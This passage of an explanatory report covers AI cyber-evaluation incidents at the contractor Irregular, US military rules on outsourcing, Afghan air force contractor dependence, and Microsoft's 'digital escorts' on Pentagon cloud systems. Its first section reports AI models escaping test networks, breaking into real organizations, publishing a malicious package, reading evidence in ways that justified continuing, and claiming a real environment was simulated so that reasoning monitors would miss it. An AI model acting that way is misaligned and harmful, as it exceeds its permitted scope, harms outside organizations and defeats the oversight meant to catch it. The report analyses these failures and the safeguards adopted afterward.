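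The description of a single scenario doesn't fit all of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic says each of the three it disclosed in July involved a different scenario, and it later found the one from January. Irregular's post is mostly about the scenario with the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The incidents may well have had the same kind of cause, but they were separate break-ins at several organizations over at least a few months.

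Irregular was also slow to say how many customers were affected. On August 7 it declined to say whether the problem went beyond Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said that it had already told Google by then. Irregular says it timed its post out of respect for its customers' disclosure processes. That is understandable for a contractor, but it meant that each customer could decide when the public would learn about a shared problem.

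### Who was watching, and who could stop a test

Irregular built and ran the test network. Anthropic supplied the model, wrote the instruction saying there was no internet access, and left out the software that normally blocks hacking requests. Anthropic now says that leaving it out is safe only if the test is properly contained. So Anthropic had removed its own safeguard while depending on one that Irregular controlled, and neither company knew that Irregular's had failed.

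Nobody was watching these runs closely enough to notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterward. It also says the company's security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all".

Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. In its first search, Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006 in which Claude had broken into a real organization. If it had reviewed a random 10% of the runs, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been

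1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

With a 1% sample, the chance would have been about 6%. Even the full search missed the January incident, because Anthropic had left out a set of records, not realizing they involved internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic and Irregular could both stop a test. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, four days before it told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular later disabled the affected test. They would also have had time to step in during a run, since the seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, so a working way for the model to end the exercise might have helped.

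During AISI's test, live security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By then the models had already taken 19 actions that AISI considered out of bounds.

### Was it the setup or the models?

Constantin argues that the incidents are mainly a supplier-management problem, because one misconfigured test explains what had looked like four developers losing control of four models. Irregular similarly says that the real domain had weak security, that most leading models could have broken into it, and that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's behavior.

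In July, Anthropic largely agreed, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. It changed its mind after studying the records in more detail, and in September said the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

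The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package. Anthropic restarted the model partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the situation, also built by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that models may act differently in a simulation, but the large gap suggests that the choice of model matters even when the setup is the same.

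Google's case supports the same conclusion, if its account is right. Gemini guessed a password in one instance and used login details it had found online in the other two, and Google says the model stopped each time once it had reached a real company. However, three good outcomes are not much evidence. An unreleased Anthropic model also stopped when it recognized a real target, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the same situation.

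Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test networks had been sealed. Irregular was therefore responsible for a serious mistake. Anthropic was responsible for supplying a model that would do harm when the contractor made such a mistake, and for not monitoring what it did. Martin noted in August that questions about legal liability were still unanswered.

### The case for outside testers

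Developers that did all their testing in-house would avoid misunderstandings with contractors, but they would lose some of the benefits of outside testing. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied tests than it could build alone and assess its models independently. Developers have commercial reasons to want a model to pass, and their staff may share the blind spots of the people who trained it. Globes estimates that Irregular's system saves developers from needing hundreds of security staff to test models by hand.

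That independence is limited because developers pay Irregular. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes that the company also helps train their models to be safer. If it then tests those models, it is partly judging its own work. A government body like AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, but AISI had an incident too.

There is also little reason to think that developers would have run the tests without mistakes. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in outside the test environment. Jeffrey Ladish, director of the nonprofit Palisade Research, told The Indian Express that companies like Irregular were needed but that testers and government regulators needed better safeguards.

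Because four developers shared a contractor, one mistake affected them all, but the contractor could also warn the others once one developer found it. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Meta and Google also learned of their incidents from Irregular. If each developer had used a different contractor with a similar flaw, Anthropic's discovery might not have helped the others until it became public and they checked their own tests.

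### What changed afterward

Anthropic kept outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models on hold for several weeks. On August 31 it announced that they had resumed, with conditions for every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every test.
- The tester has the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
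- The tester confirms that the task is possible, since a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not attack, and tell it not to use the internet instead of claiming that there is none.
- An automated monitor watches every run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

The third condition could rule out some of Irregular's usual work. The Indian Express reported that the company sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try.

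Monitoring may also miss some incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors consistently caught the behavior in these incidents. But separate monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also treated as true the model's claims that it was in a simulation. METR, an independent AI evaluation organization, agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and records for an initial eight weeks.

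The other developers have given fewer details. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on the limits of outside tests, when testers must stop, and how they report incidents. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the company had worked with its partner on changes to testing, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Meta said it would publish a full account once it had all the facts.

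Irregular has expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Nevo said in September that the company had lost no clients and that its work with the largest developers had grown over the previous year. Four developers therefore still appear to rely on one small company, though Nevo spoke before Google's incidents became public.

On November 3, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that he called the fix "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day, but he had still disclosed few technical details. The quick fix is not very reassuring, because models had been reaching the internet unnoticed since January, according to Anthropic's records.

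Lahav and AISI both argue that controlled internet access may be the best way to test some models, because real attackers use the internet. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely by early August. Anthropic is willing to consider exceptions for its unreleased models, but first wants to establish that it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

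## What United States military rules allow to be contracted out

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which work to contract out, while United States government agencies must follow laws and written policies. For the armed forces, the main document is Department of Defense Instruction 1100.22, *Policy and Procedures for Determining Workforce Mix*, which sets out how officials decide whether to give a job to a service member, a civilian employee or a contractor.

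The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued the instruction on April 12, 2010, and changed it once, on December 1, 2017. The department's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included it in September 2026 with no later change. Before a defense contracting officer can buy services, the office that wants them must use the instruction to show in writing that none of the work has to be done by government personnel.

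### The order of decision

Officials first decide whether the work is an inherently governmental function, which United States law reserves for government staff. If it is, they may assign it only to soldiers or civilian employees. All other work counts as commercial, meaning that a company could lawfully do it. Officials still keep some commercial work in-house, because another law requires it or because using a contractor would be too risky. They may contract out the rest, and whether they do depends mainly on cost.

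*Inherently Governmental Functions and Department of Defense Operations* (Luckey, Grasso and Manuel, 2009), a study for Congress, divides government work into what the government must do, what it should do, and what companies can do. Most of the argument is about the "should" group, which has grown and shrunk from one administration to the next, while the "must" group has changed least over American history. For example, the study says that owning an arms factory might make the supply of weapons more secure, which is a reason why the government should own one but doesn't make manufacturing a government function. In the study's view, people who argue that only the government may make weapons confuse these two questions.

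The goal of Instruction 1100.22 is a workforce that can carry out the military's missions at low to moderate risk. Where the government would otherwise lose appropriate control of its operations and missions, "risk mitigation shall take precedence over cost savings". Suppose a contractor could run a repair shop for $3 million a year less than the government, but with a 1% chance each year of a failure that would cost $200 million. A business might accept the offer, because the expected loss of $2 million a year is less than the savings. If the failure would also cause the military to lose control of a mission, officials following the instruction would have to reduce the risk first, even if this used up the savings.

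### Inherently governmental work

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011) gives the fullest explanation of what contractors may not do. The office, part of the White House budget office, addressed the letter to civilian agencies. But the letter also helps explain the military's position, because it uses a definition from a 1998 law and was meant to replace the various definitions in federal purchasing rules. Under this definition, a function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it.

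A function meets the definition if it passes either of two tests. One is whether the work itself uses the government's sovereign powers, however little choice the person doing it may have. Examples are arresting people, sentencing them to prison and representing the United States at an international meeting.

The other test concerns discretion. A function is inherently governmental if the person performing it can commit the government to one of several courses of action, unless existing rules limit the choice to a specified range and subject it to meaningful oversight and, where necessary, an official's final approval. A contractor can therefore compare three drones and recommend one, but an official has to decide which to buy.

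The letter forbids arrangements in which a contractor's role is so extensive, or its product so close to the final decision, that it "effectively preempt[s]" the official's judgment, even if the official signs the decision. For example, if a contractor delivers a 400-page comparison the day before a deadline, and nobody in the office understands drones well enough to question it, the official may simply sign. Agencies need enough trained staff to evaluate the work independently for as long as the contract lasts.

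An agency can't always keep control of contracted work by supervising it more closely, because federal agencies generally need special legal authority to manage a contractor's workers as if they were government employees. If an agency could keep control only by directing the workers this closely, then under the letter it is not supposed to contract out the job.

The letter also describes work "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Contractors may do this work under extra supervision. Examples include inspections, work that gives access to confidential business information, and the construction of buildings designed to prevent bugging by foreign governments. Civilian agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for this work. The Defense Department has a stricter duty to rely on contractors for it as little as practicable.

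The Office of Federal Procurement Policy received more than 30,350 comments on its draft. About 30,000 were copies of one letter asking it to reserve much more work for the government, including all security and intelligence work and the repair of weapons. About 240 were copies of another letter, which expressed concern about agencies using contractors too little. The office declined to go as far as the larger group wanted, but it added combat to its list of inherently governmental functions, along with security work that directly supports combat or may turn into combat. The office's policy letter is guidance to agencies, so a citizen can't sue an agency for failing to follow it.

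### The risk tests in Enclosure 5

Repairing a radar isn't inherently governmental, but a military that can't repair its radars may lose a war. Enclosure 5 of Instruction 1100.22 covers such risks. The following hypothetical example applies its tests to a proposed contract for repairing an air-defense force's radars.

**Independent judgment.** Officials must be able to reach their own conclusions and develop options other than those the contractor offers. Suppose the repair company says all 40 radars are worn out and recommends its own new model. If the force still employs engineers who know the old radars, they can check whether new parts would keep the radars working for another ten years. Without those engineers, officials would have only the opinion of a company that profits if they buy the new model.

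**Decisions that officials can specify and approve.** The contract should limit what the contractor may decide and list the decisions that need an official's approval. The repair company might be free to spend up to $20,000 on parts but need permission to switch off a radar that covers a border. This works well for decisions that officials can foresee. They may not be able to foresee them in some work, and the Office of Federal Procurement Policy gives the example of security in a volatile, high-risk place. If officials can't anticipate what the guards will face, they can't write down the acceptable responses in advance, so government staff may have to do the job.

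**Core capability** is the in-house staff and skill an organization keeps so that it can do or judge critical work without a contractor. For civilian agencies, the 2011 letter says this generally means enough employees to understand the agency's needs, consider alternatives, manage the work and keep critical operations going if the contractor defaults. Employees may keep operations going by doing the work themselves, bringing in another contractor, or both. An agency that can choose among several good repair companies can therefore employ fewer repair workers, though it still needs people who can judge the repairs.

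Congress has set firmer limits for major repairs to military equipment. The Defense Department must keep core repair facilities that the government owns and operates, and each military service may spend no more than half of its yearly funds for major maintenance on contractors. Because this limit applies to a service's total spending on major maintenance, a service could comply and still have nobody of its own who can repair a particular radar.

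A commander needs to know whether the contractor could do its job in a war. Military units regularly report their staffing, equipment and training, but a company's staff list can be misleading. Of 30 radar technicians on the list, eight might be military reservists who would have to leave if the government called them up, and the company might have promised another ten to a different base. The contract could require the company to disclose both facts, but the people drafting it would have to think to include that requirement.

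Officials have to consider who would take over if the contractor stopped work, and how soon. If it takes 18 months to train a radar technician and the contractor owns the only diagnostic software, a termination clause won't help much. The military could prepare by training some soldiers, buying the right to use the software, and storing its own spare parts.

**Ability to sustain and expand the work in a crisis.** Let c be the contractor's share of the normal workload, s the factor by which the government's own staff can raise their output with overtime, and w the factor by which a crisis raises the workload. If the contractor leaves, the remaining staff can do this share of the work:

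(1 − c) × s / w

If a contractor normally does 80% of repairs and the remaining government staff can work 25% harder, the staff can cover 25% of the normal workload without the contractor. If a crisis doubles the workload, they can cover only 12.5% of it. To cover 40% of the crisis workload, the government would need to do at least 0.4 × 2 / 1.25, or 64%, of the normal work itself. A peacetime trial in which the contractor stays away for a week would therefore overstate how much the staff could cover in a crisis.

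**Protection of information.** Repair records show which radars are out of service, and that information would help an enemy choose when and where to attack. Contractors can hold security clearances and work on government computers, so a job that involves secrets isn't automatically closed to them. Officials have to judge whether these protections are good enough for the information the job would reveal. The department's use of foreign engineers on its Microsoft cloud shows how hard that judgment can be.

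A contractor may fail to perform because it goes bankrupt, loses its staff to a competitor or refuses to enter a war zone. Its employees can usually resign, whereas a soldier who leaves without permission can be prosecuted. The government may be able to recover money from a company that breaks its contract, but that won't restore radar coverage during an attack.

These tests overlap, but a contract can do well on one and badly on another. The maker of the radars probably has the best technicians, which lowers the risk of poor repairs. But the maker may also be the hardest contractor to replace and the one whose advice officials are least able to check.

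### Trade secrets that need protection from contractors

The instruction also exempts work from contracting if it involves trade secrets that the department can't protect from contractors. These secrets may belong to another company. Suppose two firms submit designs for a jet engine, and the Air Force wants outside help to compare them. Few people outside the industry understand jet engines, so the best-qualified consultants may work for a third engine maker, which would benefit from seeing both designs.

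The Air Force could require the consultants to sign confidentiality agreements and keep them away from their employer's own engine projects. The exemption applies only if such measures can't adequately protect the trade secret. In that case, government employees have to make the comparison, even if they cost more or take longer.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy recommends that agencies check for conflicts of interest before awarding a contract and plan how to reduce any they find. This covers the kind of conflict that Scale AI's customers faced after Meta invested in it, but it wouldn't catch an investment made a year after the contract was signed.

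### Contractors on military operations

Once contractors deploy with troops, a second set of guidance applies. Joint Publication 4-10, *Operational Contract Support*, whose 2019 edition is the American military's doctrine on the subject, covers how commanders plan for contractors, hire them and manage them. It distinguishes contracts by where they come from:

| Type of contract | Who arranges it | Example |
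|---|---|---|
| Theater support | Contracting officers in the area of operations | Renting trucks from a local company |
| External support | Contracting offices outside the area | An American company that runs camps and kitchens |
| Systems support | The office that manages a type of equipment | The maker's technicians, who repair a new helicopter |

A commander might have all three kinds of contract on one base without having arranged any of them. The systems support contract is probably the hardest to replace, because other companies may lack the system maker's data and tools.

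Commanders can't give orders to contractors as they do to soldiers. A commander can order a military repair team to move 200 kilometers forward. If the team works for a company and its contract names one base, a contracting officer has to change the contract before the team can move. The company may ask for more money, and some of its technicians may refuse to go. The doctrine therefore calls for planners to identify which contracted services are essential and prepare for losing them.

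Britain's Reserve Forces Act 1996 created "sponsored reserves", who work for a company in peacetime and agree to military service as part of their job. If the Ministry of Defence calls them up, they do similar work in uniform and under military law. AirTanker, which provides the Royal Air Force's Voyager refueling aircraft, employs some of its crew and engineers on these terms.

The United States has no general equivalent of Britain's sponsored reserves. An American technician may also be a reservist, but a call-up could send him away from the radar he repairs. The British arrangement keeps technicians with their equipment and makes it much harder for them to refuse a dangerous posting. It does less about other risks, because a sponsored reservist's employer can still go bankrupt, and calling up its staff doesn't give the ministry the company's spare parts or design data.

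### Following the rules inside the Pentagon

The Defense Department depends heavily on contractors, which can be compatible with these rules because they allow contractors to do most commercial work. *Outsourcing National Defense* (Bruneau, 2023) reports that the department committed $420 billion to contracts in the 2020 fiscal year. In the latest breakdown Bruneau found, 51% of its contracts were for services, 41% for goods and the rest for research and development.

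The Defense Department has a great many contractors to keep track of, and its figures are poor. One source that Bruneau cites puts the contractor workforce at 464,500, while another gives 561,239 for a different year. He suggests that only the lower figure may convert part-time work into full-time equivalents, but he couldn't tell. Officials would have trouble using data like these to find out how much the whole department relies on one company, or on contractors for one skill, even if individual bases know exactly who repairs their radars.

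After a House of Representatives committee called for a review, *Optimizing Total Force Management*, by the American defense research organization CNA, examined how the department used its workforce rules. It found that outside factors affected officials' ability to follow the instruction, and that some manpower experts gave priority to getting the mission's work done.

The 2011 White House letter mentions a likely factor of this kind, a limit on staff numbers. A repair depot might need ten more engineers and have the budget for them, but have reached its limit for civilian employees. The manager can then hire a company or leave the work undone. The letter tells agencies to consider how such limits affect work that should stay in-house and to act on any shortfall, but the depot manager usually can't raise the limit. Each contract may be reasonable on its own, but after ten years the depot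 may have few engineers who can judge the contractors' work.

### The Afghan air force

The Afghan air force was an extreme case of dependence on contractors. The United States trained and equipped it, and American-funded contractors did much of the maintenance on its aircraft. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on their older, Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, but in 2017 the United States began replacing these with American Black Hawks, which the mechanics knew much less well. The switch therefore made the air force more dependent on contractors.

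In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw its forces and contractors from Afghanistan. Early in 2021 the American inspector general for Afghanistan reported that, according to the military command advising the Afghan air force, none of the force's aircraft types could stay effective in combat for more than a few months without contractors. The contractors left that spring and summer, and some tried to help Afghan mechanics by video call. The Taliban took Kabul on August 15.

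Bruneau reports that some analysts partly attribute Afghanistan's rapid fall to the reliance on contractors, especially those who maintained aircraft. In 2022, the inspector general called the withdrawal of both American troops and contractors the most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces. That conclusion doesn't separate the effect of losing the mechanics from that of losing American air strikes, advisers and confidence. Corruption, poor leadership and unpaid wages also weakened the Afghan forces, and some units surrendered without needing air support.

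The total number of contractors is a poor guide to how many worked on aircraft, because many cooked, guarded bases or translated, and far fewer repaired aircraft. Bruneau cites a count of 22,562 Defense Department contractors in Afghanistan in the fourth quarter of 2020, about a third of them Americans. Press reports put the number of American troops at 2,500 to 3,500 when President Biden decided the following spring to withdraw them. That would be roughly six to nine contractors for each soldier, although the two counts are from different dates.

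Instruction 1100.22 governs the American military's own workforce, so the Afghan arrangement didn't violate it. By the same tests, though, the Afghan air force lacked the core capability to maintain its newer aircraft and had nobody ready to replace the contractors who did. It also lost their support just as it needed to do more, because the Taliban were advancing and American air support was shrinking.

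The test for a contractor's failure to perform would have been less useful. The companies left because the American government, which paid them, had agreed with the Taliban that they would, not because they had gone bankrupt or broken their contracts. A review of only the companies' reliability could have rated them highly and still missed the danger. The Afghan government had not taken part in the agreement, so it had little say over when its mechanics would leave.

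Even so, contractors may have been the best option in the early years, because training an aircraft mechanic takes years and the Afghan air force needed to fly in the meantime. The mistake was to let the dependence last, and to deepen it with the Black Hawks, without a realistic date for Afghan mechanics to take over.

### Software that defines a threat

Contractors can also influence military decisions through the software they sell. Modern command software combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data, then shows commanders what is happening and what needs their attention. This requires an ontology, a set of categories and the relationships between them. An ontology might define a "ready" unit as one with 85% of its vehicles working, or specify which combination of troop movements counts as a threat.

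In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, Kamien (2026) argues that vendors now own many of these definitions as intellectual property and can change them without notice. He considers defining a threat a core competency of command. In his example, software with a warning threshold designed for one adversary shows green as a different adversary starts moving its forces. An experienced analyst sees signs of preparation for an attack, but she can't show her commander where the software's assumptions differ from her own because its categories are proprietary.

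He also worries about AI programming tools. A tool that tidies up code might merge two categories because they look redundant, even though military doctrine distinguishes them. Many small changes like this could alter what commanders see without anyone having decided to alter it.

Congress requires major weapons programs to use a modular design with open interfaces, so that the military can replace one company's component with another's. Kamien supports this but points out that the requirement governs how systems exchange data and doesn't regulate how each vendor defines its terms. For example, two programs might exchange a readiness figure of 85% without any technical problem, although one counts vehicles and the other counts trained soldiers. By his account, the fiscal 2026 defense act set up a structure to govern such definitions, but that structure doesn't yet cover the command software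 that needs it most.

Kamien founded a company that sells intelligence and wargaming services to national security customers, and he discloses an interest in how the military awards contracts. His evidence is mostly his own experience and hypothetical cases, and he doesn't identify a real decision that went wrong because of a vendor's definition. A program office can also review changes to its software, though he replies that such reviews usually cover one program, while the same term may mean different things in three programs.

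The contracting rules support part of his argument. The discretion test permits a contractor to adjust the threat threshold if officers set its range, approve changes and can override the result, because the contractor is then acting within limits. But if nobody in the military knows what the threshold is, the contractor's choice could preempt the commander's judgment, which the 2011 letter forbids. The rules were also written mainly for people who perform services. An official who buys a license for a finished program may not think of the definitions inside it as contracted work, and so may never apply the tests.

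Kamien proposes that the military keep its definitions separate from any vendor's software, so that it can change vendors without changing what "ready" means. A joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars would approve the definitions and record every change. This would take a lot of work because software needs exact rules where doctrine leaves room for human interpretation. An earlier military project to translate doctrine into machine-readable definitions ran into this problem. A board that took six months to approve a new category could also leave commanders with outdated definitions in a fast-moving war.

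Generative AI may create a similar dependence without a large new contract. Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military's Weakest Link* (2026), an opinion article by the independent analyst Michael Cody, cites reports that the Pentagon's generative AI platform had more than a million users within months of its launch. Cody argues that by relying on outside companies' models, the Pentagon has put speed and availability ahead of autonomy and control. He expects discipline to erode as the tools become part of everyday work.

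His argument is a forecast, and he doesn't report a failure on this platform, but a review before signing would miss the loss of core capability he describes. A staff officer might use a model to correct grammar in March and to draft options for her commander in June. By the following year, her office may have nobody who regularly writes options without it, even though the contract hasn't changed. The 2011 letter tells civilian agencies to keep reviewing their contractors' work after the award. Those reviews could catch this problem if they also covered how employees use the software.

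In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products, including Claude, within 180 days. Staff who had used Claude only to save time could switch to another model or do the work themselves. An office that had stopped doing the work itself would have had to relearn it in that time or become dependent on a different company.

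## Foreign engineers on the Pentagon's cloud: Microsoft's "digital escorts"

For nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers abroad, some of them in China, helped maintain cloud systems that held sensitive Defense Department data. The department's rules barred foreigners from accessing that data, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances enter the engineers' commands for them. These "digital escorts" often couldn't tell what the commands would do. The news organization ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. The department and Congress then banned part of it.

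### Rules for military data held by suppliers

The department's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sorts cloud services into four "impact levels" by the data they may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Level 4 for unclassified information that still needs protection, Level 5 for more sensitive unclassified information, and Level 6 for information classified up to secret. Microsoft used escorts at Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations.

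At those two levels, the department required anyone working with the data to be a U.S. citizen, national or permanent resident. "No Foreign persons may have such access," the department wrote in its cloud requirements.

Contractors also hold military information on their own computers. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, which the department began writing into contracts in November 2025, they must show that those computers meet one of three levels of security. Contractors can assess themselves at the lowest level, and government assessors check the highest. The program doesn't apply to government systems that contractors run for the department.

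A separate federal rule covers companies that work with classified information. A company counts as under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its business in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, even if that power has never been used. The company can't hold a clearance until it reduces the risk, for example by putting government-approved American directors in charge of the classified work. Because the rule is about who controls a company, it did little to address American companies like Microsoft employing engineers in China.

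### How an escorted repair worked

If a server in the department's cloud needed an update to fix a bug, for example, an engineer in China might file an online request to take on the work, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two would meet on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer would briefly describe the job and send the commands. The escort would then copy and paste them into the department's system.

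Microsoft said its foreign workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Whether that was true depended largely on what counted as access, as in the dispute over whether cloud providers' staff could take Anthropic's model weights. The engineer never logged in to the server, but a command had the same effect when an escort typed it. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea", though he thought the range of systems an engineer could disrupt was limited.

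The engineers also learned in detail how the government's cloud worked. A spy among them could use this knowledge to plan a later attack, even if every command he sent was harmless.

Microsoft hired many of its escorts through staffing companies. One of these, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. In January 2025 it advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour, which was more than twice the federal minimum wage but low for someone expected to check cloud engineers' work. Applicants needed a "secret" clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Insight Global said it evaluated applicants' technical abilities and trained the people it hired.

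The government gives security clearances to people it trusts with secrets, whether or not they can read code. One of Insight Global's escorts said colleagues got their jobs "because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers", and that the work varied too much for them to learn it properly. This escort had raised the problem with Microsoft repeatedly over several years.

The escorts could keep an engineer from seeing passwords or personal information, and they could end a suspicious session and report it. Microsoft also kept logs, ran automated code reviews and had an employee in the United States review requests through a process called Lockbox. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the escort system, said these controls left minimal risk. But Microsoft declined to give details of Lockbox, so outsiders can't judge whether its reviewers would have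 caught what an escort missed.

### Why Microsoft chose escorts

Before the cloud, federal agencies ran their own servers, mostly with their own staff. In 2011 the government set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check the security of companies that wanted to take over this work. The Defense Department's citizenship rule was a problem for Microsoft, which relied on engineers in India, China and the European Union.

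Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who dealt with federal officials, said the department suggested that Microsoft hire Americans to maintain the government's cloud. He told ProPublica that the extra labor would have made the move too expensive for the government, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance". Nair said the escorts also helped Microsoft get to market faster.

A former employee who worked on Microsoft's cybersecurity strategy objected that the plan was too risky, and said Crowley and a senior executive dismissed the concern. Crowley didn't recall the discussion. Microsoft received FedRAMP approval to handle highly sensitive data in June 2016 and began using escorts around the same time, hiring them through the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. A project manager on that contract also objected, doubting that the pay would attract people able to do the job.

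Escorting was an established practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, had guidelines for maintenance in places such as restricted government offices. Under them, technicians who were foreign or lacked clearances needed an escort who was both cleared and "technically qualified". An escort with modest technical skills can still keep an office visitor away from restricted files, but cloud maintenance is done almost entirely through commands, so an escort who doesn't understand them can't supervise much of the work.

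Under Microsoft's arrangement, a cleared American entered every command and could refuse to enter it, but usually had only the foreign engineer's explanation to judge it by. The arrangement would therefore have done badly on the military's test of independent judgment.

Better training could have closed only part of the gap, because judging whether an unfamiliar change to a cloud service is safe takes much of the knowledge needed to make it. Erickson said that only the people at Microsoft who worked on the underlying services knew how to fix them when something went wrong. If Microsoft had hired escorts with that knowledge, it would have lost much of the savings that made escorting attractive, and those escorts might have been able to do the repairs themselves.

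### What the department knew

ProPublica asked the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, about digital escorts. A spokesman who had asked more than three dozen people replied that "literally no one seems to know anything about this", according to *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat*, a 2026 podcast episode. Microsoft then pointed to a security plan it had submitted to the government. A few days later, DISA confirmed that it used escorts in some unclassified systems.

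Microsoft has argued that it disclosed the arrangement in such plans and that the government approved it. ProPublica obtained the plan dated February 28, 2025, which runs to 125 pages and describes "Escorted Access" in a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who needed access, but didn't mention China or foreign engineers, or explain that the escorts might work for a staffing company. An official could easily have assumed that "non-screened" meant an American employee who hadn't yet had a background check.

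DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. Kratos, the outside company that assessed Microsoft's security each year, could also have noticed the problem, but Microsoft chose and paid Kratos, as the government's process allowed. Microsoft said it had demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that payment influenced its findings, and did not answer when asked whether its assessors knew that the people being escorted could be foreign. The department therefore relied on Microsoft to do the work, describe it accurately and hire the company that checked the description.

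The department also received a direct warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about the escorts to a department hotline and wrote to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him and three other people connected to the company, then closed the case that August and referred the information to DISA's managers. ProPublica found no proof of Schiller's belief that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government, but other sources confirmed what he said about the escorts.

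John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, said he "probably should have known about this". He later called it a case of not asking Microsoft "the perfect question". That explains how a reviewer could have misread the plan. But according to Crowley, department officials were worried about Microsoft's foreign staff years earlier and had asked who would be "behind the curtain". If Crowley is right, some officials once understood the problem and the department later lost track of it. Microsoft did not respond to questions about his account.

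### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Three days after the first article appeared, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud. ProPublica reported that the company wouldn't say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them, or whether it would keep using escorts. Microsoft also confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other government agencies. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record about whether they used escorts for their federal customers, and Oracle didn't respond.

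Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud services, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. In August his office said the review was complete and had identified possible actions, but declined to describe them.

Hegseth announced in a video later that month that he was ending the use of Chinese nationals on the department's cloud, according to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. He also told all software vendors to find and end any Chinese involvement in the department's cloud, sent Microsoft a letter of concern, and required an outside audit at no cost to taxpayers. A letter of concern is milder than a cure notice, in which the government warns a contractor to fix a failure or risk losing the contract. The department acknowledged that Microsoft's program was "designed to comply with government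 contracting rules".

The restrictions that followed were narrower than Hegseth's first statement:

| Date | Source | Position on foreign engineers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hegseth, on X | Nobody from any foreign country should ever maintain or access the department's systems |
| August 2025 | Hegseth's office | "View-only" work under escort may be an acceptable risk, depending partly on the engineer's country |
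| September 2025 | Revised cloud requirements | Only people from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the cloud, and any foreign workers need qualified escorts |
| December 2025 | Defense policy act for fiscal 2026 | People from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not have direct or indirect access |

The act closes the loophole for those four countries. The ban, in Section 1692, applies even when an American supervises the work, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), an analysis for government contractors.

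Accounts of the act differ on whether the ban depends on citizenship or location. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of the countries concerned, which is also what Representative Elise Stefanik's draft, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), proposed. But Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain countries. A citizenship test would exclude a Chinese citizen in Seattle but not an Indian citizen in Shanghai, and a location test would do the reverse. Officials in Shanghai could pressure either person if they worked there.

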